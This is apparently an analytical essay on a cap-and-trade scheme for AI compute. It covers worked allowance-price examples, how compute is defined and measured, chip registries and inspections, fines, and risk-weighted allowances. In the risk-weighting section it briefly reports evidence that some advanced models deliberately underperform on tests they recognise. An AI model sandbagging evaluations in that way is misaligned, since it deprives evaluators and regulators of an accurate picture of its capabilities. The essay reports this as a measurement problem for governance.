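The first row matters most. A coal plant has roughly the same emission factor throughout its life, whereas the same chip can run a compute-intensive method one day and a more efficient one the next. Compute-saving methods therefore count as capacity alongside chips. DeepSeek, for example, used a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. As with a solar farm, the developer has to pay up front, in this case for research, engineering and a new training run, before the design saves any compute.

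But anyone can use a published method, whereas a solar farm produces electricity only for its owner. Bornstein and Bedi observe that the leading companies adopt new research and apply it at larger scale. Copying makes light methods easier to spread but less rewarding to invent, so it could raise or lower total investment. The example below leaves out this effect.

The example also follows Chile in requiring allowances for use, whereas Plan A would require them for building chips. Growiec and colleagues note that selling allowances before anyone builds makes evasion harder. However, a developer would need no allowances for chips it already had, so Plan A would give it no reason to use them less.

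### An example with known demand

Customers want 100 units of AI output. Developers already have enough heavy capacity to supply all of it, at a running cost of $10 and one allowance per unit of output. The light method costs $7 per unit to run and needs 0.4 allowances, but developers have not yet built any light capacity. The x-th unit of light capacity costs $(9 + 0.3x) to build, and the cost rises because developers convert the easiest work first. All costs are for a single period, and every developer is a price-taker.

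Without a cap, nobody builds light capacity, since even the cheapest unit costs about $16 in total against $10 for the heavy method. An allowance price p adds p to the cost of heavy output and 0.4p to the cost of light output. Developers build light capacity until the two methods cost the same:

10 + p = 7 + 0.4p + 9 + 0.3x

which simplifies to

p = 10 + 0.5x

The x-th light unit costs $(6 + 0.3x) more than a heavy one and saves 0.6 allowances, so this price is the extra cost per allowance saved.

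Total use is 100 − 0.6x. If the regulator sets a cap K between 40 and 100, developers build x = (100 − K)/0.6.

| Cap | Light capacity | Heavy output | Allowance price | Output price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0 | 100 | $0 | $10 |
| 94 | 10 | 90 | $15 | $25 |
| 76 | 40 | 60 | $30 | $40 |
| 58 | 70 | 30 | $45 | $55 |
| 40 | 100 | 0 | $60 | $70 |

The cap of 110 is not binding, so it changes nothing. The cap of 76 cuts compute by 24% without reducing output, whereas the developer in Bornstein and Bedi's model could cut compute only by accepting worse performance. At a cap of 40, developers produce everything with the light method, and under a lower cap they could not meet demand.

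Investment also responds more steadily in the example than in Chile, where tightening an already strict cap mainly made producers build earlier. The example has only one period, so a tighter cap can only make developers build more, not build earlier.

Under the cap of 76, customers' bill rises by $3,000, from $1,000 to $4,000, but the change of method adds only $480 to the cost of producing the output, raising it from $1,000 to $1,480. Of the $2,520 difference, $2,280 goes to whoever first owned the allowances, which is the government if it auctioned them. The other $240 goes to developers whose light capacity was cheaper to build than the fortieth unit.

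### Adding uncertain demand

Now suppose that demand will be either 80 or 120, with equal odds, and that developers must build light capacity before they find out which. The cap is 96. If demand were certain to be 100, they would build 6.7 units and an allowance would cost $13.30.

When demand is 80, the cap doesn't bind and allowances are worth nothing. Light capacity still earns $3 a unit, because heavy output sets the price at $10 and light output costs $7 to run. When demand is 120, compute use is 120 − 0.6x, where x is the light capacity developers have built. This fits under the cap only if x is at least 40 units.

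The fortieth unit costs $21, so it has to earn $21 on average. It earns $3 when demand is low and 3 + 0.6p when demand is high. The average, 3 + 0.3p, equals $21 when p is $60. Re-trading prices are therefore $0 or $60, and developers pay the average, $30, at the auction.

This result depends on customers buying all 120 units at any price. With allowances at $60, each unit of output costs $70. If customers would pay no more than $60, a developer using the heavy method could pay at most $50 for an allowance. A light unit would then earn 3 + 0.3 × 50 = $18 on average, and developers would stop at 30 light units. In the high-demand case, they would need 102 allowances to make all 120 units but would have only 96, so they would fall six units short.

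| | Demand certain at 100 | Demand 80 or 120, always met | Demand 80 or 120, customers pay up to $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light capacity | 6.7 | 40 | 30 |
| Re-trading price, low demand | – | $0 | $0 |
| Re-trading price, high demand | – | $60 | $50 |
| Auction price | $13.30 | $30 | $25 |
| Output unmade, high demand | – | 0 | 6 |

Average demand is 100 throughout, so uncertainty alone causes the increases in price and investment. In the Chilean study, by contrast, the uncertain scenarios also had higher demand.

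The developer that builds the fortieth unit loses $18 if demand is low and gains $18 if it is high, a considerable risk that the average doesn't show. The example assumes that developers care only about the average, but a young company that could not survive the loss would build less.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The Chilean study, *An Emissions Trading System to reach NDC targets*, assumes perfect competition on the grounds that new companies had entered the electricity market. Bornstein and Bedi describe frontier AI as an oligopoly, in which a challenger would need tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips. AI also differs from electricity in its products, its customers and the rewards for being first.

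The next table again uses the cap of 76 and known demand. The first row repeats the earlier result. In the second row, customers buy half a unit less for every dollar the output price rises. Each later row keeps this responsive demand and changes one more assumption.

| Assumption | Light capacity | Allowance price | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed demand, many developers | 40 | $30.00 | 100 |
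| Responsive demand | 22.4 | $21.20 | 89.4 |
| Four developers own all light capacity | 19 | $25.20 | 87.4 |
| One developer owns all light capacity | 13.1 | $32.30 | 83.9 |
| Light method suits only 15 units of demand | 15 | $30.00 | 85 |
| Rivalry adds 10 units of demand | 34.1 | $27.10 | 96.5 |
| Even odds that the government lifts the cap | 12.7 | $32.70 if the cap stays | 83.6 if the cap stays |

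### Responsive demand

If customers buy less when output becomes expensive, developers can meet the cap partly by producing less. In the example, this nearly halves investment in the light method and lowers the allowance price by almost a third. The Chilean model assumes fixed demand, so it probably overstates investment as well as prices.

Responsive demand also means that a weak cap, between 95 and 100, reduces AI output without changing how developers produce it. With fixed demand, developers can save compute only by building light capacity, so the allowance price jumps from zero to just over $10 as soon as the cap falls below 100. With responsive demand, output falls first. A cap of 96 gives an allowance price of $8, which is too low to make light capacity worth building.

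Developers still invest more when demand is uncertain. If demand could turn out 20 units higher or lower than expected, developers would build 12.7 units under the same cap of 96, and the auction price would be $16.40.

Investment can also increase demand. *Power Couple?* (2026) models AI companies that invest in clean electricity and finds that cheaper power can lead them to use more compute, which economists call a rebound effect. Light methods could cause a similar rebound by making AI output cheaper. Under a binding cap, the extra demand could not increase counted compute. It would only make the allowance price fall less than it otherwise would.

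### Few developers

A large developer has a reason to build less than a price-taker would. *AI for AI* (2026), a study of power plants for data centres, explains that new capacity adds sales but lowers the price the owner earns on its existing plants. In the example, each extra unit of light capacity lowers the allowance price by $1.20. Output then sells for less, and every other light unit earns $0.72 less. A price-taker ignores this loss, but a developer that owns a quarter of the light capacity bears a quarter of it. Investment falls from 22.4 to 19 units with four such developers, and to 13.1 with only one.

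*A Tax-Subsidy Scheme for Efficient Investment in Renewable Generation Capacity* (Karimi Gharigh, Varawala and colleagues, 2024) presents a small electricity market with the same problem. A clean producer has three units of capacity and could add more at $9 each. Five units would be best for society, but expanding from three to five would lower the peak price from $13 to $11. The producer therefore builds nothing, even though its polluting rival already pays a tax for the damage its pollution causes.

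The paper's larger simulation finds the opposite, with too much investment. Ten producers on a test network build 1,835 MW when 66 MW would be best, and the waste lowers welfare by 4.25%. The size of this excess deserves little weight, because strategic investment stays at 1,835 MW when building costs rise by half but changes with the upper limits set on new capacity. The simulation does show that large companies can overbuild as well as underbuild.

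One reason to overbuild is to keep smaller rivals out. *Modelling an electricity market oligopoly with a competitive fringe and generation investments* (Devine and Siddiqui, 2020) models two large and two small companies with data based on the Irish power system. Under perfect competition, each builds 713 MW, or 2,852 MW in total. When the large companies use their market power, they typically build 2,941 MW between them and the small ones build nothing. At times, a large company runs a plant that costs €41 per MWh to operate while the price is €34. It accepts the loss because a higher price would encourage the small companies to invest, which would reduce its profits at the winter peak.

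Total investment in the paper's model therefore hardly changes, and consumers pay only 1–2% more, but ownership becomes much more concentrated. The split between the two large companies is also unpredictable. In one equilibrium they build 2,765 MW and 176 MW. In another, with identical prices, one builds 2,941 MW and the other builds nothing. Emissions also differ between equilibria. A binding compute cap would hold total compute constant, but it would not determine which developer ended up with the light capacity.

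In other two-stage models, results depend on when companies commit to capacity and how strongly they compete afterward. *Generation capacity expansion in imperfectly competitive restructured electricity markets* (Murphy and Smeers, 2002) compares companies that choose capacity first with companies that choose capacity and output together. When the two-stage game has an equilibrium, its outcome lies between that of the one-stage game and perfect competition. *Open versus closed loop capacity equilibria in electricity markets* (Wogrin, Hobbs and colleagues, 2012) shows that stronger competition in the second stage can reduce investment in the first. Falbo et al. (2016) find that a company's new renewable plants can leave its fossil plants idle, but that the renewable plants earn well whenever a fossil plant sets the price. A developer with a large stock of heavy capacity would face a similar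 trade-off.

Whether large AI developers would invest too much or too little in light methods probably depends on how easily smaller developers can adopt them. If smaller developers can copy these methods, a large developer gains little by investing less, because others will invest instead. If only a few companies have the necessary staff and chips, underinvestment is more likely. Apart from their investment choices, large developers could also influence the allowance price by withholding spare allowances.

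Market power is also difficult to add to the Chilean equations. Devine and Siddiqui tried the same type of model with two large companies that expect to raise the price by producing less. The large companies build nothing, the small ones expand to 1,736 MW each, and one large company earns less than it would under perfect competition. The large companies make this mistake because the method does not let them anticipate how small rivals will react. Devine and Siddiqui therefore solved each large company's problem with the small companies' reactions built in. This is much harder, and they found an equilibrium in only 72 of 2,000 attempts.

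### Differentiated products

A megawatt-hour from a solar farm can replace one from a coal plant if it comes at the right time. AI products are less interchangeable. A light model may be good enough to summarise emails but not to find a flaw in a mathematical proof. If the light method suits only 15 units of demand, developers cannot build the 22.4 units they otherwise would. The allowance price then rises from $21.20 to $30, and more of the cut comes from lost output.

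Differentiation also gives developers more power over their own prices. A developer with loyal customers can charge more and sell less, so it needs fewer allowances, which lowers the allowance price. The allowance price could therefore rise or fall overall, but both effects reduce output and tend to reduce investment in the light method. The electricity models are of little use here. Devine and Siddiqui find so many equilibria partly because customers do not care who supplies their power, whereas AI customers would care more about their supplier.

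### Gains from being ahead

The reward for being first could be very large for an AI developer, whereas an electricity company earns little extra by producing its next megawatt-hour before a rival does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gets a dominant prize and everyone faces a risk of catastrophe. Under some conditions in the model, companies invest as fast as possible even though they expect to lose, on average, by doing so.

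Such rivalry increases the demand for compute. Suppose it doubles the value that Bornstein and Bedi's developer places on performance. If the allowance price stayed at 0.01, the developer's compute use would rise from 7.07 back to 10, its level before the scheme. A fixed tax at that rate would allow the same increase. Under a cap, developers would bid for the same number of allowances until the price tripled to 0.03 and use fell back to 7.07.

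In the two-method example, 10 units of extra demand raise both the allowance price and investment in the light method. Rivalry can also make a slack cap bind. A cap of 104 has no effect when demand is fixed at 100, but if rivalry raises demand to 110, developers build 10 light units and the allowance price is $15.

The effect may differ between leaders and followers. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), earlier work on races studied how companies pre-empt or leapfrog each other and how those that fall behind become discouraged. A discouraged developer might stop investing and sell its allowances to the leader, which would leave even fewer competitors.

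A cap on total compute also does not control how developers use that compute. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that dividing an industry among more competitors shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Compute under a binding cap would be such a pool, so developers could stay within the cap while moving compute from safety research to faster development.

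### Doubts about the cap

Light capacity pays off only if allowances remain scarce. If developers believe there is an even chance that the government will lift the cap of 76 after they have built, they build 12.7 units of light capacity rather than 22.4. The auction price falls from $21.20 to $16.40, but if the cap stays in place, the re-trading price is $32.70.

*Random carbon tax policy and investment into emission abatement technologies* (2024) reports a similar effect for a carbon tax. In its simulations, producers invest less in cutting emissions when future tax rates are random, and average emissions after 10 and 15 years are higher than under a predictable tax. Producers also invest less if they doubt that an announced tax increase will happen. The subsidy that Karimi Gharigh and colleagues propose to correct investment likewise depends on the regulator keeping to its announced rules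 for the life of the plant.

A low auction price could therefore mean either that developers can save compute cheaply or that they do not expect the cap to last. If they doubt the cap, they build too little light capacity, and allowances become expensive when the cap takes effect. The high price then gives them a stronger case for asking the government to relax the cap.

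## Choosing what an allowance counts and checking the count

The numerical example assumed that everyone could see how much compute each developer used. A real regulator would have to define the unit and then find a way to count it. An error in either step can loosen the cap as much as issuing extra allowances would.

### Candidate units

| Unit | What it captures | What it misses | Aim it suits |
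|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Capacity to run AI | The speed of each chip and how heavily its owner uses it | Slower growth, as in Plan A |
| Chip-hours | Time that chips spend working | Speed differences between chip models | Record-keeping for any scheme |
| Training FLOP | Computation that builds models | Inference | Safer training, as in Christoph's proposal |
| Inference FLOP | Computation that serves customers | Training and research | Efficient services |
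| Energy | Electricity use and, roughly, emissions | Gains in FLOP per unit of electricity | Lower emissions |
| Risk-weighted FLOP | Compute adjusted for how dangerous evaluators judge it | The physical total | Rewards for safeguards |

These units diverge as technology improves. Suppose a developer replaces its chips with the same number of newer ones that are twice as fast and draw the same power. Its chip count, chip-hours and energy use stay the same, but the number of FLOP it can perform doubles. A scheme that capped chips to slow growth would therefore have to weight each chip by its speed.

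Bornstein and Bedi give the example of one-megawatt allowances. A megawatt is a rate, so a yearly allowance would presumably cover one megawatt for a whole year, or 8,760 megawatt-hours. Data centres already have electricity meters, and counting electricity fits the aim of reducing emissions. But a data centre that runs on hydropower would need as many allowances as one that uses the same amount of electricity from coal. Bornstein and Bedi would correct for this by giving users of clean power more free allowances.

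A cap on only training or only inference requires a clear distinction between the two, which is becoming harder to draw. *Training compute thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites models that do long calculations before they answer and developers that train models on text generated by other models. Generating that text is technically inference, but it serves training. If only one of the two required allowances, developers would gain by classifying ambiguous work as the other.

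Another possible unit is the token, a fragment of text that a language model reads or writes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, favour tokens as the basis for a tax, partly because providers already bill by the token. They concede that the number of tokens in a sentence depends on its language and on the software that splits it into tokens. Tokens also measure compute poorly, because a model with 500 billion parameters uses about 100 times as many FLOP per token as one with 5 billion.

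### Measuring emissions and compute

Power companies measure carbon dioxide in two main ways. A monitor in the smokestack can record the gas's concentration and the exhaust flow, which together give the tonnes emitted per hour. Or the company can multiply the amount of fuel it burns by an emission factor for that fuel. Burning a tonne of coal that is 65% carbon, for example, produces about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, because each tonne of carbon forms 3.67 tonnes of the gas. The company's fuel bills provide an independent check.

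AI has no equivalent of the smokestack monitor yet, so the usual method resembles the fuel calculation:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is the peak rate of each chip in FLOP/s, and U is the utilisation, the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve. If 100,000 chips with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s run at 40% utilisation for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), they perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

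The European Commission (2025) recommends this formula in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Developers use the guidelines to judge whether a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes it poses a "systemic risk". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

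Utilisation is the hardest term to verify, because it comes from the developer's own logs. The Joint Research Centre study puts it between 20% and 60% for language models. Across that range, the same 100,000 chips would perform between 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A second method estimates compute from the model instead of the chips. Training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. A model that used a trillion parameters per token and trained on 52 trillion tokens would need about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which matches the cluster above. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% below a more detailed calculation.

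A regulator can compare the two methods to check a developer's report. In 23 cases where developers had published enough information, the methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Joint Research Centre study would treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. That margin may be adequate for a threshold, which only has to separate very large models from the rest, but it is far too lenient for allowances, because a developer would save money on every unit it failed to report.

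### Which peak rate to use

Bornstein and Bedi take the maximum rate of an H100 to be 133.8 teraFLOP/s, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is the 16-bit rate of the chip's general-purpose circuits. AI work consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which the H100 does on specialised circuits called tensor cores. Nvidia's white paper on the chip gives preliminary figures of 120 teraFLOP/s for the general-purpose circuits and 1,000 for the tensor cores.

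Nvidia's final specifications list 1,979 teraFLOP/s, marked with an asterisk, for 16-bit work on the tensor cores. According to a footnote in an earlier Nvidia (2024) data sheet, such figures assume "sparsity", a technique that skips some multiplications by zero, and the rates are half as high without it. The rate without sparsity is therefore about 989 teraFLOP/s, the figure the Commission uses and over seven times Bornstein and Bedi's. The table applies four ratings to 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation.

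| Rating | TeraFLOP/s per chip | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, general-purpose circuits | 133.8 | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 989 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit, tensor cores | 1,979 | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit, tensor cores with sparsity | 3,958 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |

The choice also affects Bornstein and Bedi's estimate of how many chips OpenAI needs. They assume that an H100 reaches half its maximum rate and conclude that it would take about three seconds to answer a query of 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. It would take 12 seconds at half of 133.8 teraFLOP/s and 1.6 seconds at half of 989 teraFLOP/s.

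The regulator can avoid such errors by measuring utilisation against the same rating it uses for the peak. A chip that achieves 396 teraFLOP/s runs at 40% of its ordinary 16-bit rate and 20% of its rate with sparsity. Multiplying either rate by its own percentage gives the same count, but a developer could halve its count by multiplying the ordinary rate by 20%.

Another question is whether operations in different number formats should count equally. An 8-bit number is less precise than a 16-bit one, but it takes up half as much memory and the H100 can process it twice as fast. The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their format. The Joint Research Centre study gives this some support, reporting that a model trained in 32-bit format performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit format with the same number of FLOP.

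Counting operations equally at every precision would matter more under an allowance scheme than under a threshold. A developer that moved from 16-bit to 8-bit training and kept its chips equally busy would need twice as many allowances if they covered operations, but no more than before if they covered chip-hours or energy. The definition should also cover integer arithmetic, which the H100 performs as fast as 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. Otherwise, developers could avoid the cap by switching to integer operations, which are not technically FLOP.

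### Which work to include

A finished model depends on much more computation than its final training run. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for deciding what to count. The principles are meant for laws with thresholds, but most also apply to allowances.

| Principle | Consequence for an allowance scheme |
|---|---|
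| Count all the compute that a developer spends on a project | Failed runs and supporting models need allowances |
| Leave out free, open resources that others made | A developer needs no allowances for a model it downloads |
| Leave out work that only reduces risks to society | Safety work is free, but developers may relabel other work |
| Allow reasonable estimates | The regulator has to stop estimates from drifting downwards |
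| Require itemised reports | Auditors can compare each job with chip records |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | Spending records offer a second check on the count |
| Update the rules regularly | A new definition changes how tight the cap is |

The second principle has an exception, because a developer could otherwise train most of a model, release it openly and then treat it as a free resource. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest counting anything the same developer released within, say, the previous six months.

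The European Commission counts compute more narrowly. It excludes tests of the finished model, and failed experiments if they contribute only lessons for the staff. It includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material made by AI models), unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

There is more disagreement about distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a stronger "teacher". The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher, but Casper and colleagues would. They cite DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of R1, the more powerful model from which V3 had learned.

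A count can also miss much of the compute used in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. In AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, choosing each practice move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while learning from it took 10¹¹. Counting only the learning step would miss more than 99% of the compute. The Joint Research Centre study would count both steps, and the Commission's general rule seems to require this too, since it covers all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

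The next table applies the three sets of rules to an invented project that uses 310 units of compute.

| Activity | Joint Research Centre study | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning, including all attempts | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Private synthetic data | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Failed runs and experiments | 0 | 0 | 60 |
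| Training the teacher model | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Training a model to score answers | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Capability tests | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 125 | 155 | 310 |

Much of this disagreement arises because a threshold applies to a model, so somebody has to decide which compute belongs to that model. A cap on all AI compute would avoid that decision, because every activity in the table runs on chips and the developer could hand in allowances for each one when it happens. The developer would hand in allowances for training a teacher model in the year it did the training, and would not have to count that compute again when it later used the teacher to train another model.

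This is a strong argument for covering all use, despite Bornstein and Bedi's concern that a cap on training would damage research. A scheme that covered only training would need detailed rules about synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and developers would organise their work around those rules. The Joint Research Centre study also advises regulators not to exempt particular techniques, because it is hard to tell from hardware records which technique used which FLOP.

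The same reasoning counts against exempting safety work. Casper and colleagues want the exemption so that developers are not penalised for reducing risks, and would require an auditable justification for each claim. But the methods that make a model safer often make it more capable too. Under a binding cap, a developer would save the price of an allowance for each unit of compute it relabelled as safety work.

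### Checking the count

Verification begins with the chips. A registry would give each chip an identifier at the factory and record every sale and move until its owner scrapped it. Ansari (2026) reviews 20 possible mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and considers such a registry feasible in the near term. Fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023, so the regulator would have few sites to monitor for new chips.

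The owners would then declare where their chips are and how they are connected. The United States had a similar rule under a 2023 executive order, which required companies to report clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the combined peak rate of the 100,000 chips in the earlier calculation. A later order revoked that order in January 2025.

Electricity use can help check the declarations. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, plus whatever the rest of the site needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests comparing actual power draw with expected draw, since a large excess could come from undeclared chips.

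Next, the regulator would compare the hours the chips were available with how the developer reported using them. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. Suppose the developer reports 180 million for training, 20 million for customers and 6 million for repairs and idle time. That leaves 10 million unexplained. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, those hours could supply about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

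Cloud companies already keep most of the records for this comparison, because they bill customers for chip time. Software can also help identify the type of work from power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, though nobody has systematically tested them against developers that try to disguise their work. A developer could also split a job among several cloud companies. For a developer that owns its data centres, there may be no outside record.

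*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using devices that both sides have vetted to record random samples of the data passing between servers. Inspectors could then check whether the traffic fits the declared job.

Inspectors can also visit and examine a random sample of chips. If an operator had tampered with 1% of them, a sample of 300 would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one tampered chip. The sample does not have to grow with the data centre, which keeps inspections affordable. But sampling works only for chips at the declared site.

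A meter on the chip would be the closest counterpart to a smokestack monitor. The H100 already has counters that track FLOP, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner could alter the readings through the chip's built-in software. More secure designs would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof case, or spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each circuit would hold a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and would disable part of the chip when the allowance ran out.

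Ansari rates the main mechanisms as follows.

| Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Deployable now | Do not cover developers' own data centres |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough checks | Cannot separate AI from other heavy computing |
| Physical inspection | Deployable now | Labour-intensive and not continuous |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Secure identifiers need more research |
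| Location checks by signal delay | Near-term | An owner might relay signals to fake a location |
| On-chip metering | Needs research and development | No working prototype |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Needs research and development | No secure and efficient method yet |

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By that estimate, they would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034 if chip companies started now.

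A national scheme probably doesn't have to wait that long. A regulator could combine billing records, declarations and inspections with evidence from whistleblowers and enforcement through the courts. A treaty between rivals could rely on fewer of these, and Ansari finds that the mechanisms it would most need are the least mature. This favours counting chips rather than FLOP in an international scheme, because governments could monitor chip factories mostly with existing methods, while counting every FLOP in another country would require hardware that doesn't exist yet.

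### Smuggled chips

The most relevant evidence on hidden chips comes from American export controls. Ansari cites an assessment that the controls have mostly succeeded in limiting the spread of the most advanced chips, but he also cites documented cases of companies evading them by re-exporting chips through third countries. Another study he cites used customs data to identify those countries. This evidence shows that chips are smuggled and through which countries, but not how many.

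Every 10,000 smuggled H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, roughly 40% of the compute used in the 90-day run described earlier. A registry would record that these chips had left the factory, but not where they had gone.

Location checks could narrow the search. A server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari reports an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. A smuggler could leave a chip disconnected, but a registered chip that stopped replying would give the regulator a reason to investigate.

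### How errors loosen the cap

In the two-method example with known demand, capping use at 94 units, down from 100, gave an allowance price of $15. If every developer's count is 10% too low, the original 100 units are counted as 90. The cap then no longer limits use, the allowance price falls to zero and nobody builds light capacity.

A tighter cap still binds under the same error but loses much of its effect. With a 10% undercount, a cap of 76 allows about 84 units of actual use. Light capacity then falls from 40 units to 26, and the allowance price falls from $30 to about $25.50.

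Current European practice would allow larger errors. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure, so a developer that used 100 units could report as few as 77. Caps of 77 or more would then not constrain that developer, and the cap of 76 would barely do so. Under the Joint Research Centre study's approach, developers could also leave out minor techniques that together account for less than 20% of the total.

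An allowance scheme could not simply adopt these margins, though they are reasonable for their original purpose. According to the study, even a large overestimate might turn 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP into 4 × 10²⁵, while thresholds usually differ by factors of ten.

A regulator can easily correct a known error that is the same for every developer. If it knows that all counts are 10% too low, it can issue 84.6 allowances instead of 94. Errors that vary between developers do more damage, because a developer with a lenient auditor pays less than its rivals for the same compute. Errors are also unlikely to cancel out, since developers gain from underestimates and lose from overestimates.

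Some emissions monitoring schemes substitute a deliberately high figure when a company's data are missing. A compute regulator could do the same, for instance by assuming 60% utilisation unless the developer proved that its chips had achieved less. This would give developers a reason to keep good records.

### Setting the fine

A developer that is one allowance short can either buy it or hope that nobody notices. If an allowance costs $30 and the chance of detection is 20%, the expected cost of cheating is 20% of the fine. Cheating is therefore unprofitable only if the fine exceeds $30 / 0.2 = $150 per missing allowance. In general, if p is the allowance price and d the chance of detection, the fine F must satisfy

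F > p/d

If the developer must also buy the missing allowance when caught, a fine of just over $120 is enough, because being caught then costs it $150 in total.

The necessary fine falls as detection improves, from $600 at a 5% chance of detection to $60 at 50%. The Joint Research Centre study recommends protected channels for whistleblowers, which could be one of the cheapest ways to improve detection.

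A fixed fine could fail to deter cheating when demand is high, which is when the cap matters most. In the example with uncertain demand, developers pay $30 for an allowance at the auction, and the re-trading price is later either $0 or $60. A fine of $160 has an expected value of $32, which is enough to deter cheating at the auction price. If demand is high, an allowance costs $60, and developers would save money by cheating. The regulator should therefore tie the fine to the current price of an allowance.

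An upper limit on fines has a similar weakness. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million. At €150 per missing allowance, the company would reach that limit at 200,000 allowances, and further cheating would not increase the fine.

Neither AI proposal gives a figure for penalties. Bornstein and Bedi want harsh penalties, while Christoph suggests random audits with penalties that escalate. Escalation helps against repeat offenders, but a developer in a race may care most about a single training run. Very high fines would also burden honest developers with uncertain records, who would hold spare allowances in case an auditor disagreed with them.

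### Risk-weighted allowances

Under Christoph's proposal, if evaluators give a developer a weight of w, the developer needs w allowances for each unit of physical compute, so K allowances cover K/w units. Christoph does not suggest specific weights, but with a weight of 0.5, for example, 76 allowances would cover 152 units.

At an allowance price of $30, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 saves $15 per unit of compute. A developer that uses 40 units would save $600, so it would be willing to spend up to that much on better security and testing.

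But the incentive weakens as more developers respond to it. If all of them earned a weight of 0.5, their 100 units of compute would require only 50 allowances. The cap of 76 would no longer limit them, so allowances would be worth nothing and a low weight would save no one money. The regulator could restore the original limit by issuing 38 allowances instead of 76, but it would have to do so before the auction or take back allowances that developers had already bought.

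Setting weights that average 1 would not solve the problem either. Suppose half of all compute has a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5. At first, 100 units require 25 + 75 = 100 allowances. But an allowance covers two units for a developer with the low weight and only two-thirds of a unit for one with the high weight. The safer developers can therefore outbid the others, and as they buy more allowances, the same cap permits more compute.

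For Christoph, this may be acceptable because the extra compute goes to developers with stronger safeguards, but under Plan A it would defeat the purpose of the cap. To get both a firm limit and an incentive for safety, a government could require one allowance per unit from everyone and use part of the auction revenue to reward good evaluations.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) offers a more explicit formula, modeled on how bank regulators weight assets by risk. "Effective Compute-at-Risk" multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each scored from 0 to 1. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5, would score 1.2 × 10²⁶. Mehta intends the score to determine how many safeguards a model needs, not how many allowances.

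The formula would have two drawbacks as a basis for allowances. A powerful model in complete isolation has almost no reach and would score close to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum for the most capable models. He also measures autonomy and reach relative to the most advanced current systems. An unchanged model would therefore need fewer allowances each time a rival released a more autonomous one, and the cap would gradually loosen.

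Both approaches depend on evaluators, whose judgements would be worth a great deal of money to developers. Mehta cites evidence that some advanced models deliberately underperform on tests they recognise, so even an honest evaluator could set the risk weight too low. Christoph recommends compute because it is a physical quantity and spares regulators subjective judgements about what a model can do, but risk weights would bring those judgements back.

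## How developers can do more with less counted compute

A cap can lose its effect even if every count is accurate, because developers keep finding ways to do more with each FLOP. A power company that replaces a coal plant with a wind farm supplies the same electricity without the emissions. When an AI developer replaces compute with a better algorithm, the counted compute falls, but the model can still do everything it could before. This serves Bornstein and Bedi's aim of saving power, but it weakens a cap meant to slow AI down, such as Plan A's.

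Developers can improve their algorithms and data, hire more researchers, use inference in place of training, learn from a rival's model, or run work on chips that the scheme does not cover.

### Better algorithms and data

Effective compute combines the amount of computation with how well developers use it:

E = A × C

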